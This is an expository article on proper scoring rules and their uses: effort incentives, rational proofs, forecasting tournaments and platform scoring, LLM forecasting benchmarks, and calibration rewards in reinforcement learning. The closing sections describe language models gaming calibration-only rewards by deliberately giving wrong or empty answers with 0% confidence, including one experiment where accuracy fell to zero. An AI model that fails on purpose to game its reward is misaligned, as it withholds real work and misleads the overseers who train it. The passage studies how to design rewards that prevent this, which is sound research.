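When tosses are cheap enough, a rule with a lower index produces more accurate forecasts. Doubling every payment would lower the index, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Neyman and colleagues scale each rule so that a forecaster who always says 50% earns nothing and a forecaster who knows every coin's true probability earns 1 on average. The table gives the index on this scale and the approximate number of tosses when each toss costs a millionth.

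| Rule | Tosses of a 50% coin | Tosses of a 10% coin | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 1,230 | 2,410 | 0.253 |
| Boosting loss | 1,530 | 1,970 | 0.255 |
| Log | 1,610 | 1,610 | 0.260 |
| Brier | 1,730 | 1,040 | 0.279 |
| Spherical | 1,840 | 760 | 0.296 |

The log score makes the same number of tosses worthwhile for every coin, because its weight is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the factor p(1 − p) in the formula. The Brier and spherical scores make more tosses worthwhile for coins near 50% and far fewer for lopsided ones. The average error is about 3% above the minimum under the log score, 10% under the Brier score and 17% under the spherical score. These differences are fairly small, and the ranking would reverse for someone who mostly forecasts events near 50%.

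The rule that minimises the average size of the error has a weight that grows like t^(−1.4) near zero, slightly faster than the log score's, so its losses have no upper limit. Neyman and colleagues also consider payers who care more about large errors and so want to minimise the average of some higher power of the error, for which other rules are best. The log score is nearly optimal for the fourth power and the Brier score for the sixteenth, and for still higher powers the spherical score is the best of the familiar rules. As the power goes to infinity, the best rule's weight becomes proportional to t(1 − t), which makes the typical error the same for every coin. The theorems hold as the cost of a toss approaches zero, and simulations with larger costs showed the same general pattern.

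### Designing a rule to reward effort

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rule gives a forecaster the strongest reason to work when every payment must lie between 0 and 1. The forecaster can either report what everyone already believes or do the work and report a better-informed belief. The payer wants to maximise the difference in expected payment between these two options.

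The best rule puts all its weight on one threshold, the forecaster's initial belief. If that belief is 50%, the payer pays 1 when the forecaster's report is on the same side of 50% as the outcome, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call such rules "V-shaped" because the graph of the expected payment against the forecaster's belief is a V.

Suppose the work will move the forecaster from 50% to either 45% or 55%. The work raises the expected payment by 0.05 under the V-shaped rule, but by only 0.0025, the variance of the new belief, if the payment is 1 minus the Brier loss. If the work moved the belief by one percentage point, the gains would be 0.01 and 0.0001. The Brier score can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the best rule at rewarding work that reveals little.

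To set the V-shaped rule's threshold well, the payer needs to know the forecaster's starting belief. Suppose the payer sets the threshold at 50%, but the forecaster starts at 30% and the work would lead to 25% or 35%. The work then adds nothing to the expected payment under the V-shaped rule, but adds 0.0025 under the Brier score. Li and colleagues prove that, when the payer doesn't know the starting belief, the Brier score's worst-case incentive is at least 1/32 of what any fixed rule can guarantee. The comparison covers situations in which the ideal rule would give equally strong incentives. Like any threshold loss, the V-shaped rule isn't strictly proper, but mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score fixes this while barely weakening the incentive.

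The gains can be larger when there are several questions. Li and colleagues were motivated by students who grade each other's work. Suppose a marking scheme has ten independent parts, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and a student who reads the work carefully has a 10% chance of finding out the answer to each. If the teacher scores every part with the V-shaped rule and averages the results, careful reading raises the expected score by 0.05. If the student may instead choose which part to be scored on, careful reading raises it by 0.33, because the student has a 65% chance of being certain about at least one part. This assumes the student reads either everything or nothing. Later work covers students who can study each part separately, with rules that score them on several chosen parts.

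In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) limit only the expected payment to an honest forecaster. Individual payments can therefore be arbitrarily low, which allows the log score. They assume that the payer knows only roughly what the forecaster could learn and wants to maximize the smallest possible gain from learning. They find that either the Brier or the log score can be best.

The Brier score is the best smooth rule for the worst case when the next piece of information could arrive at any starting belief and is guaranteed only to move that belief with some minimum variance. This result holds in the limit as the minimum shrinks towards zero, where the worst case is a starting belief at which the rule's weight is lowest. When the expected payment is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the Brier score has a weight of 8 at every belief, while every other smooth rule's weight falls below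 8 somewhere. The log score's weight, for example, falls to 5.8 at 50%.

The log score is the best smooth rule when the forecaster learns by tossing a coin, as in the model of Neyman and colleagues, and the number of tosses grows without limit. A toss hardly moves a belief near 0% or 100%, so the rule needs a larger weight w(p) there. A rule's performance depends on the lowest value of p(1 − p)w(p), leaving out beliefs extremely close to 0 or 1. This product is 1.44 at every belief for the log score. For the Brier score, it falls from 2 at 50% to 0.72 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%.

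Chen and Yu's second result supports using the log score for repeated simulations, because these are much more like coin tosses than like information that can arrive anywhere with the same minimum variance. Neyman and colleagues reach a slightly different rule for the same coin because they minimise the average error, while Chen and Yu maximise the smallest incentive to toss again.

### Paying for an answer nobody can check

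A payer can also use a scoring rule to pay for the answer to a purely mathematical question. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) considers a formula with n yes-or-no variables, which can be set in 2ⁿ ways. Checking whether one setting makes the formula true is easy, but counting all the settings that do is believed to be extremely hard. A payer with little computing power wants to get the count from a powerful prover but can't verify it.

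1. The prover claims that y settings make the formula true.
2. The payer picks one setting at random and checks whether it makes the formula true.
3. The payer treats y/2ⁿ as the forecast probability that it would, and pays the prover by the Brier score.

The probability that a random setting works is the number of working settings divided by 2ⁿ, so reporting the correct number maximises the expected payment. If 3 of 8 settings work, claiming 3 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.234, and claiming 4 increases that loss by (1/8)² ≈ 0.016.

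The payer never sees a proof, and can trust the count only because the prover wants the money and knows the answer. Azar and Micali show that this method works for every problem in #P, the class of problems that count solutions when each solution is easy to check. Under standard assumptions, ordinary one-message proofs are strictly less powerful. Azar and Micali chose the Brier score because the payer has a fixed budget and the Brier loss is bounded.

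### How little a miscount costs

A count that is wrong by one changes the claimed fraction by 2⁻ⁿ and so adds exactly 2⁻²ⁿ to the expected Brier loss. Under the log score, the extra loss depends on the true count. These are the figures for n = 20, which gives about a million settings:

| True count | Claimed count | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
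| 1 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 524,288 (half) | 524,289 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

When only one setting works, claiming that two do adds over 300,000 times as much loss under the log score as under the Brier score. When about half the settings work, being off by one adds only twice as much. Even the larger losses are of order 2⁻ⁿ, so they halve with each additional variable. The log score also needs some adjustment here, since a claim of zero could lead to an infinite loss.

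Tiny incentives are enough for Azar and Micali's prover only because it computes for free. Suppose instead that a prover pays a ten-thousandth of a cent for each check, a Brier loss of 1 costs it $100, and about half the settings work. Checking every setting costs $1.05. If the prover samples settings instead, it should stop after about 5,000 checks, by the same reasoning as for the coin. Those checks cost half a cent, and the typical error of 0.7 percentage points reduces the expected payment by another half a cent. The prover therefore saves about a dollar by giving a rough estimate. With 50 variables, the estimate costs the same, but checking every setting would cost over a billion dollars.

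Raising the payment is a very expensive way to get an exact count. Suppose a prover has checked all but one of the million settings, and the last has a 50% chance of working. Guessing whether it works, instead of checking, adds only half of 2⁻⁴⁰ to the expected loss. The last check is worthwhile only if a loss of 1 costs the prover more than $2.2 million, although the entire count costs about a dollar.

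The problem gets worse when the payer asks several successive questions, because the prover might lie now to earn more later. Azar and Micali prevent this by multiplying the payment for each successive answer by a factor slightly smaller than the smallest loss a lie can cause. With 20 variables, the second answer then earns less than a trillionth as much as the first, and the third less than a trillionth as much as the second. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) therefore treats the gap between the best and second-best messages as a property of each protocol, with a lower bound that is easy to compute.

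### Making errors expensive

A payer who only needs to know whether more than half of the settings work can use the V-shaped rule. The prover answers yes or no, and the payer pays 1 if a random setting agrees with the answer. If the count is one above half, a wrong answer lowers the expected payment by 2 × 2⁻ⁿ, while under Brier a wrong report can lower it by as little as about 2⁻²ⁿ. If 60% of the settings work, a wrong answer under the V-shaped rule loses 0.2 regardless of the number of variables, and the prover needs only a small sample to find the right answer.

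Another solution is to ask about smaller counts. In later work, Azar and Micali applied the method to circuits whose gates count how many of their inputs are on. A gate with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 possible counts, so a prover who is off by one loses a millionth of the budget under Brier. The loss shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows, and the payer can check the answer without reading the whole input. Guo and colleagues introduced *rational arguments*, which need to work only against provers limited to efficient computation.

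A payer with more than one prover can also compare their answers. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) sets their payments with a Brier score, shifted and rescaled so that no payment is negative. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) includes the size of the incentive in the definition. A protocol has a *utility gap* of u if a wrong answer always loses at least 1/u of the budget. The counting protocol above has a u of 2²ⁿ, but the paper studies protocols in which u is polynomial, logarithmic or constant. A budget of just over u times the cost of computing the answer is enough to make the work worthwhile if a lazy prover would certainly be wrong. The budget has to be twice as large if a guess would be right half the time.

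## What do forecasting tournaments show about the choice of rule?

Proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, but invented examples don't show how often this happens with real people. The simplest way to find out is to rescore existing forecasts under another rule. The ranking barely changes in some groups of forecasters and changes almost completely in others.

### The same forecasts under different rules

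The largest of these comparisons, in Bickel's (2007) *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, uses five years of midterm exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford, which 1,030 students took. Each exam had 15 multiple-choice questions with four options, and students gave a probability to every option instead of picking one. The instructor graded them by the log score, and Bickel calculated what the Brier and spherical scores would have given. The order of the total grades hardly changed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.991 between log and Brier and 0.992 between log and spherical.

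Rankings on single questions were less stable. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped by at least 21% in the ranking if the instructor had used Brier instead of log. This can happen because the Brier score depends on how a student spreads probability over the wrong answers. A student who gives 60% to the right answer and 40% to one wrong answer has a Brier score of 0.32. Another who gives 52% to the right answer and 16% to each of three wrong answers gets 0.31, which is better. Bickel thinks such results would look arbitrary to students, and prefers the log score where rankings matter.

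Even when two rules' rankings are highly correlated, individuals can also place very differently under each. Bickel rechecked a 1970 experiment in which 30 people forecast the weather. Its author had concluded that the rules gave essentially the same rankings. The correlation between Brier and log was 0.88, but switching from log to Brier would have moved one person up 11 places and another down nine.

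On a single yes-or-no question, the Brier, log and spherical scores always rank forecasters in the same order, because whoever gave the higher probability to what happened does better under all three. Their totals over several questions can still produce different rankings. Merkle and Steyvers found an example in data from a website that asked the public to forecast world events. Visitors chose which questions to answer, so few people had answered the same ones, but ten forecasters had 21 yes-or-no questions in common. The last column of the table uses a rule from the beta family (α = 9, β = 3) with an average threshold of 75%.

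| Forecaster | Brier rank | Log rank | Beta rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores is only 0.15. Forecaster 1 falls from third under Brier to last under log because they tended to make extreme forecasts, and the log score heavily penalised the wrong ones. Forecasting 0.1% for two events that then happened would add 0.66 to an average log loss over 21 questions, more than the 0.59 gap between the best and worst of the ten forecasters.

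Ten people are a small sample, and Merkle and Steyvers accept that rankings might be steadier in a larger group. They suggest choosing the average threshold first, because rules with the same average threshold usually gave similar rankings. But the Brier and log rules ranked these ten people very differently, even though both treat misses and false alarms symmetrically.

### Questions about unlikely events

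Merkle and Steyvers also compared 624 forecasters with the average forecast of everyone who answered the same questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%, which is the usual "wisdom of crowds" result. Under a beta rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, the average beat only 333, or 53%. That rule has a mean threshold of about 10%, so it suits someone for whom a miss is roughly nine times as bad as a false alarm.

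The website usually worded its questions so that "yes" meant a change, such as a new war or the fall of a leader. The crowd was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some of the changes that did happen. Individuals predicted change more often and so avoided some of the heaviest penalties. Someone worried about rare upheavals therefore has a good reason not to rely on a Brier ranking. But the asymmetric rule barely distinguishes between forecasts above 70%, which makes it a poor choice for general use. Under each symmetric rule, including Brier and log, the crowd beat just over 80% of individuals.

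A tournament that uses the Brier score also gives forecasters little reason to work on unlikely events. Suppose it includes 100 independent questions, each with a 1% chance of "yes". One forecaster correctly answers 1% for each, and another answers 0.1%.

| What happens | Brier total, 1% | Brier total, 0.1% | Log total, 1% | Log total, 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No event | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 0.10 |
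| One event | 0.990 | 0.998 | 5.60 | 7.01 |

Under Brier, the two totals differ by about 0.01 in either case. Saying 70% instead of 60% about one ordinary event that then happens improves the Brier score by 0.07, about seven times the difference between saying 1% and 0.1% on all 100 questions. The log score makes that choice matter more, but the result still depends on luck. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the overconfident forecaster wins under every strictly proper rule.

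### Do people report the same beliefs under every rule?

Rescoring assumes that people would have made the same forecasts under another rule. In theory they would if both rules are proper, since honesty is optimal under every proper rule. *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games* (Palfrey and Wang, 2009) tested this in a laboratory with 48 students. The students watched recordings of pairs of people playing a simple two-move game and forecast each next move. A third earned money by the log score, a third by the quadratic (Brier) score, and a third by a linear rule, which paid them in proportion to the probability they had given to the actual move. The linear rule isn't proper, because it is equivalent to absolute error.

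All forecasts had to lie between 10% and 90%, because the log score has no limit at zero.

| Payment rule | Average distance from 50% | Forecasts of exactly 10% or 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 10.2 points | 2.5% |
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% |
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% |

The linear rule produced the most extreme forecasts, as theory predicts, although two thirds were still less extreme than the rule rewards. The gap between the two proper rules was unexpected. It is about 2.4 standard errors, but each group had only 16 people, so its exact size is uncertain. The players chose each move about half the time. Forecasts under both proper rules had some relation to the players' moves, while forecasts under the linear rule had none.

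Risk aversion is one possible explanation. Proper rules reward honesty only for people who want to maximise their average payment. Someone who dislikes risk will accept a slightly lower average in return for a smaller spread, and so shades their forecast towards 50%. Bickel worked out how far, using a standard model in which a person's *risk tolerance* is roughly the amount R for which they would just accept an even chance of winning R or losing R/2. To compare the rules fairly, Bickel scaled them so that saying 50% earns nothing and being certain and right earns the same stake under each. These are the best reports for someone who believes 90%:

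| Risk tolerance | Log | Brier | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the stake | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| Equal to the stake | 71.1% | 68.0% | 66.5% |

Bickel found that the log score nearly always had the smallest worst-case distortion, even though its losses have no limit. All three rules work well when the stakes are moderate.

But risk aversion can't explain what Palfrey and Wang saw, because their subjects earned less than a dollar per forecast. Under their log payment, even someone with a risk tolerance of only $35 would lower a 90% forecast by only about 0.3 percentage points. Perhaps people avoid forecasts that have a visibly bad possible outcome. A wrong forecast of 90% earned 19 cents under the quadratic rule and lost 4 cents under the log rule. Whatever the cause, rescoring forecasts made for the Brier score with the log score may exaggerate the disagreement between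 the rules, because people who expected the log score might have been more cautious.

### How Good Judgment and Metaculus keep score

Large forecasting platforms have to score people who answer different questions at different times. The Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used the Brier score, and its public successor, Good Judgment Open, also uses it. Metaculus uses scores built on the log score. Both platforms let people update their forecasts and average the score over the time a question is open.

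Both also compare forecasters with each other, because a Brier score of 0.2 is good on a hard question and bad on an easy one. Metaculus's peer score is 100 times the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. If one person says 80% and two others say 60% and 50%, the first gains 38 points if the event happens and loses 80 if it doesn't. Subtracting other people's scores doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, since forecasters don't control what others report.

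The choice of rule affects which questions people answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) lists several such problems. A forecaster who has an average Brier score of 0.16 and wants to lower it should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. Relative scores reduce this problem but reward copying. Suppose two people say 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. The copier's Brier loss is 0.04 below the average of the other two whether or not the event happens. If the platform adds up relative scores, people can therefore gain by copying the crowd on every question. Either Sempere or Lawsen, who was then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that copying could bring a newcomer into the top 100 within months.

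Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one top forecaster said they had commented less after realising it was better for them not to share. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying people partly for the accuracy of the group's forecast. This works only if forecasters are paid their scores directly, because when scores divide up a fixed prize, helping a rival still costs a forecaster money.

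Their most serious finding concerns averaging over time. When an event happened early, Good Judgment Open closed the question and averaged the score over the days it had been open, not the days originally planned. Suppose a deal has a 10% chance of being announced after two weeks, and otherwise the question closes with a "no" after a year. If the deal goes through, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. A "yes" therefore has 26 times the weight of a "no". As with the multiplier for storms in an earlier section, the best report is

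26 × 0.1 / (26 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 74%

If a forecaster's total score is divided by the time a question was actually open, then for a two-year question with a 1% chance of ending on the first day, reporting 88% on that day gives the best expected score. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 in place of 1%.) Dividing by the planned length instead makes the score proper again, and Metaculus already did so in 2021.

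Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but that other participants voted against fixing it. Its professional forecasters use a platform with a proper score. The flaw still casts some doubt on one well-known result from the tournament, that pushing the crowd's average towards 0% or 100% improves it. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and can't happen later. Under the flawed score, where lower is better, a forecast of 75% has an expected score of 0.150, while 60% has 0.168. Under a correct Brier score, 60% does better. Sempere and Lawsen think the effect on the tournament's findings was probably small, and Good Judgment's reported lead of 35% to 72% over other teams is much too large for the flaw to explain.

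### Why a prize for first place breaks a proper rule

Few tournaments pay people according to their scores. Most give prizes or titles to whoever comes top, which changes what it is best to report even when the scoring rule is proper. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, another thinks 90%, and whoever scores better on this one question wins. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% and the second stays at 90%, the first wins if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance. The first forecaster's expected Brier loss rises by 0.0225, but their chance of winning quadruples. The second then has a reason to go above 95%, and so on up to 100%.

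Switching to another familiar proper rule wouldn't help, since they all pick the same winner here. The problem shrinks with more questions but doesn't disappear. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with 100 people and 30 numerical questions. A perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while skilled forecasters who made some of their forecasts too narrow did so about 15% of the time. Real contestants also shape their entries to place well. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data science site Kaggle, modelled what his rivals would submit and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

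Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give a strict incentive for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A fixed number of yes-or-no questions has finitely many possible outcomes, and a given report either wins or loses in each. There are infinitely many possible beliefs to report, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

Their solution is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. Let S be 1 minus the Brier loss, so that higher is better. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

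1/n + (1/n) × (own S − average S of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. Everything in the formula apart from the forecaster's own S is outside their control, so the chance of winning is itself a proper score. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% has these chances, by their own estimate:

| Report | Best score wins | ELF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |

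ELF works whatever people's attitudes to risk, because they either win the prize or don't, so they have nothing to hedge. But the incentive to be honest is weak, because honesty raises the chance of winning by about one percentage point here, and by less with more contestants.

The lottery also limits the choice of rule to scores with a worst possible value, because a chance of winning can't be negative. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest of this kind that encourages honest forecasts can reliably favour whoever is more accurate by the log score. An organiser who wants to use the log score could clip the forecasts, for example to between 1% and 99%.

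### How many questions it takes to find the best forecaster

With 100 contestants, ELF never gives anyone more than a 2% chance of winning, however good they are. For tournaments with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore run a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster wins if there are enough questions, but the number needed can be very large, because even a perfect forecaster facing 99 terrible ones wins only about 2% of the lotteries, while each of the others wins about 1%.

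*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of questions needed grows like n log n for these lotteries. It proposes another method that needs only about log n, the same growth as if everyone were honest. This method adds up each forecaster's S over all questions and picks a winner at random, with chances proportional to e^(η × total). When η is small, one question hardly changes anybody's chances, so each forecaster is close to maximising an ordinary proper score. If the questions are independent and η = 0.00125, for example, it is never worth a forecaster's while to move a report more than half a percentage point from their true belief.

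The next table shows how many questions are enough to guarantee a good winner 95% of the time. A good winner is one whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is at most 0.1 above the best forecaster's.

| Method | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| One lottery per question | 440,000 | 68 million |
| Chances proportional to e^(η × total) | 390,000 | 570,000 |

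These are worst-case guarantees, and a real tournament might need far fewer questions. But 0.1 is a large gap between forecasters, and reducing it to 0.01 would multiply every number of questions by 100. The Kaggle basketball contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions. With questions in the thousands, organisers can therefore make honesty optimal, or have a fair chance of finding the best forecaster if everyone happens to be honest, but they have no guarantee of both.

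Related questions make this harder. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which either every event has a 25% chance or every event has a 75% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Before anything happens, the right forecast is 50% for each event. But if one person says 25% throughout and another says 75%, one of them will almost certainly beat the person who says 50%, however many questions there are. Elections are a milder case, because a national swing affects every seat. If each question is strongly linked to a block of at most b questions, including itself, and only weakly linked to the rest, the guarantee for the third method in the table needs b² times as many questions, or 100 times as many for blocks of ten.

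Both papers by Frongillo's groups use the Brier score throughout. The 2021 paper says the method should extend to other rules but leaves that for later work.

### Rankings of language models

AI developers now use the same scores to compare language models. Some benchmarks, such as ForecastBench, use questions about future events, so forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replay past events instead. They gave 12 models 230 events from the betting site Polymarket, with a search tool that returned only news published up to a chosen date. Each model made forecasts at several dates per event, and they ran the whole test four times, for a total of 3,188 forecasts per model.

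Ye and colleagues report the Brier score and the average gap between each model's log score and the market's, so it is possible to compare the two orders. When the models could search but kept no notes between dates, the orders were identical except for the last two places:

| Model | Brier score | Log score relative to market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.554 | −0.138 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.564 | −0.186 |
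| GPT-5.4 | 0.586 | −0.237 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.695 | −0.743 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.699 | −0.594 |

These Brier scores add up squared errors over all the outcomes, and higher log scores are better. The rank correlation between the two scores over all 12 models is 0.99. It is also 0.99 when the models keep notes, and 0.97 when they can't search. Nemotron does better than gpt-oss by Brier but worse by log in all three settings, which suggests that Nemotron more often gives very low probabilities to things that happen.

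The winner changes if the models are ranked by accuracy, meaning how often the outcome they rated most likely occurred. GPT-5.5 was right 57.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 56.4%, but Sol did better on both proper scores. Market prices beat every model on all three measures, with a Brier score of 0.498. Traders could use information that wasn't in the news archive, so this is weak evidence of how the models would compare with people who had the same sources.

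The models' ranking is much steadier than that of Merkle and Steyvers's ten forecasters, probably in large part because a few bad misses matter far less among 3,188 forecasts than among 21. The choice of events may also contribute, since Brier and log differ most on forecasts close to 0% or 100%, and Ye and colleagues left out events whose actual outcome the market already considered nearly certain. Their comparison also doesn't include a lopsided rule like the one that erased most of the crowd's lead over individuals, so it doesn't show whether the same models would rank highest for someone who mainly wants warning of unlikely events.

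## Which reward makes a language model both answer well and state honest confidence?

The language models in the last section forecast events that they couldn't influence. But a model that states its confidence in its own answer also chooses that answer, so it can make its confidence accurate by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could reply "potato" and correctly state 0% confidence.

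Developers usually use *reinforcement learning* to teach models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't encourage honest confidence or answers of "I don't know", because a guess never earns less than no answer. Adding a proper score for the stated confidence fixes this, but whether the combined reward still favors right answers depends on the score and on the size of the reward for a right answer.

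### Failing on purpose

Suppose the best answer a model can find has a chance p of being right. If the reward is only the negative of the Brier loss, giving that answer with an honest confidence of p earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is below zero unless p is 0 or 1. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, the highest possible reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the usual point for a right answer and subtract the Brier loss of the stated confidence. They call this method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. An honest model now expects

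p − p(1 − p) = p²

This always rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance. With the log loss instead, an honest model expects p minus the Shannon entropy of p:

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

As p increases from zero, the expected reward falls to −0.31 at about 27% and doesn't return to zero until about 65%. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore gets −0.07 on average from an honest attempt, and would score higher by failing on purpose, which gives zero.

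| Chance of being right | Brier only | Point + Brier | Point + 2 × Brier | Point + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A model could also fail only some of the time, for example by writing gibberish in a third of its answers and lowering its confidence to match. This is never the best option. All these curves bend upwards, so the highest point between zero and p is always at one end, where the model either fails every time or tries its hardest.

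### How much a right answer must be worth

Damani and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the reward is λ for a right answer minus the loss under a proper score. The best confidence to state for any answer is its actual chance of being right. Choosing an answer more likely to be right never lowers the expected reward if, at every confidence level, the loss after a right answer exceeds the loss after a wrong one by at most λ.

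The slope of an honest model's expected reward at p is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. (At the best report, a small change in the stated confidence has no effect, so only the change in the chance of being right matters.) For the expected reward never to fall as p rises, the bonus for a right answer must be at least the excess loss, which is how much more the scoring rule penalizes a right answer than a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, the excess loss is 1 − 2p, so a bonus of one point is enough. One point is also enough for the spherical score. For the log score, the excess loss is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus is enough. With a one-point bonus, a right answer at 1% confidence earns −3.6 and a wrong one earns −0.01.

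Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, let the rewards for right and wrong answers be any smooth functions of the confidence c, written f(c) and g(c). They prove that a model can't gain by failing on purpose or misstating its confidence exactly when three conditions hold:

- f′(c)/(1 − c) and −g′(c)/c are the same function.
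- That function is never negative.
- As c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The function in the first two conditions is the weight function w from earlier sections, so those conditions only require the rule to be proper. The third also requires that, when confidence is almost zero, the reward for a right answer be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. Other confidence levels don't need checking, because f(c) − g(c) never falls as c rises.

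So a reward can safely set no limit on the penalty for confident mistakes, provided that it limits the penalty for correct answers given with low confidence.

### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and its confidence in the answer. They also trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems.

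| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Damani and colleagues trained the "second model", a separate network the same size as the first, to predict whether the first model's answers were right. RLCR did at least as well with one network, and its accuracy was within a percentage point of the accuracy from correctness-only training.

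On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had always claimed to be certain. But a low calibration error is easy to achieve, as in Brier's weather data. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier loss of 0.235. RLCR's Brier loss was 0.21, so it told good answers from bad ones only a little better than a constant confidence would. It gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant. On mathematics, RLCR's Brier loss was 0.17, compared with about 0.20 for a constant.

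RLCR's advantage was clearer on six datasets not used in training. On these, the model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.24 with the second model. An error of 0.21 is still large.

The reward improved calibration much more than the written analysis of doubts did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model rewarded only for correctness to write one, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The benefit of RLCR depends on the model. It reduced the error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

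### Training for calibration alone

Earlier methods rewarded a model only for the accuracy of its stated confidence. Rewarding Doubt, which Paul Stangel, David Bani-Harouni and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a clipped log score. Even with clipping, a wrong answer with the lowest allowed confidence earns almost the maximum reward, so the model still has an incentive to answer wrong on purpose.

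Damani and colleagues tested a method of this kind using the Brier score, starting from the model they had already trained for correctness. The model began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

Rewarding Doubt avoids this by letting the reward change only how the model states its confidence, not how it answers. When Damani and colleagues did the same, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. But right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only 53% of the time, so the model had learned little more than its own average accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that training answers and confidence together may improve both, or that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point.

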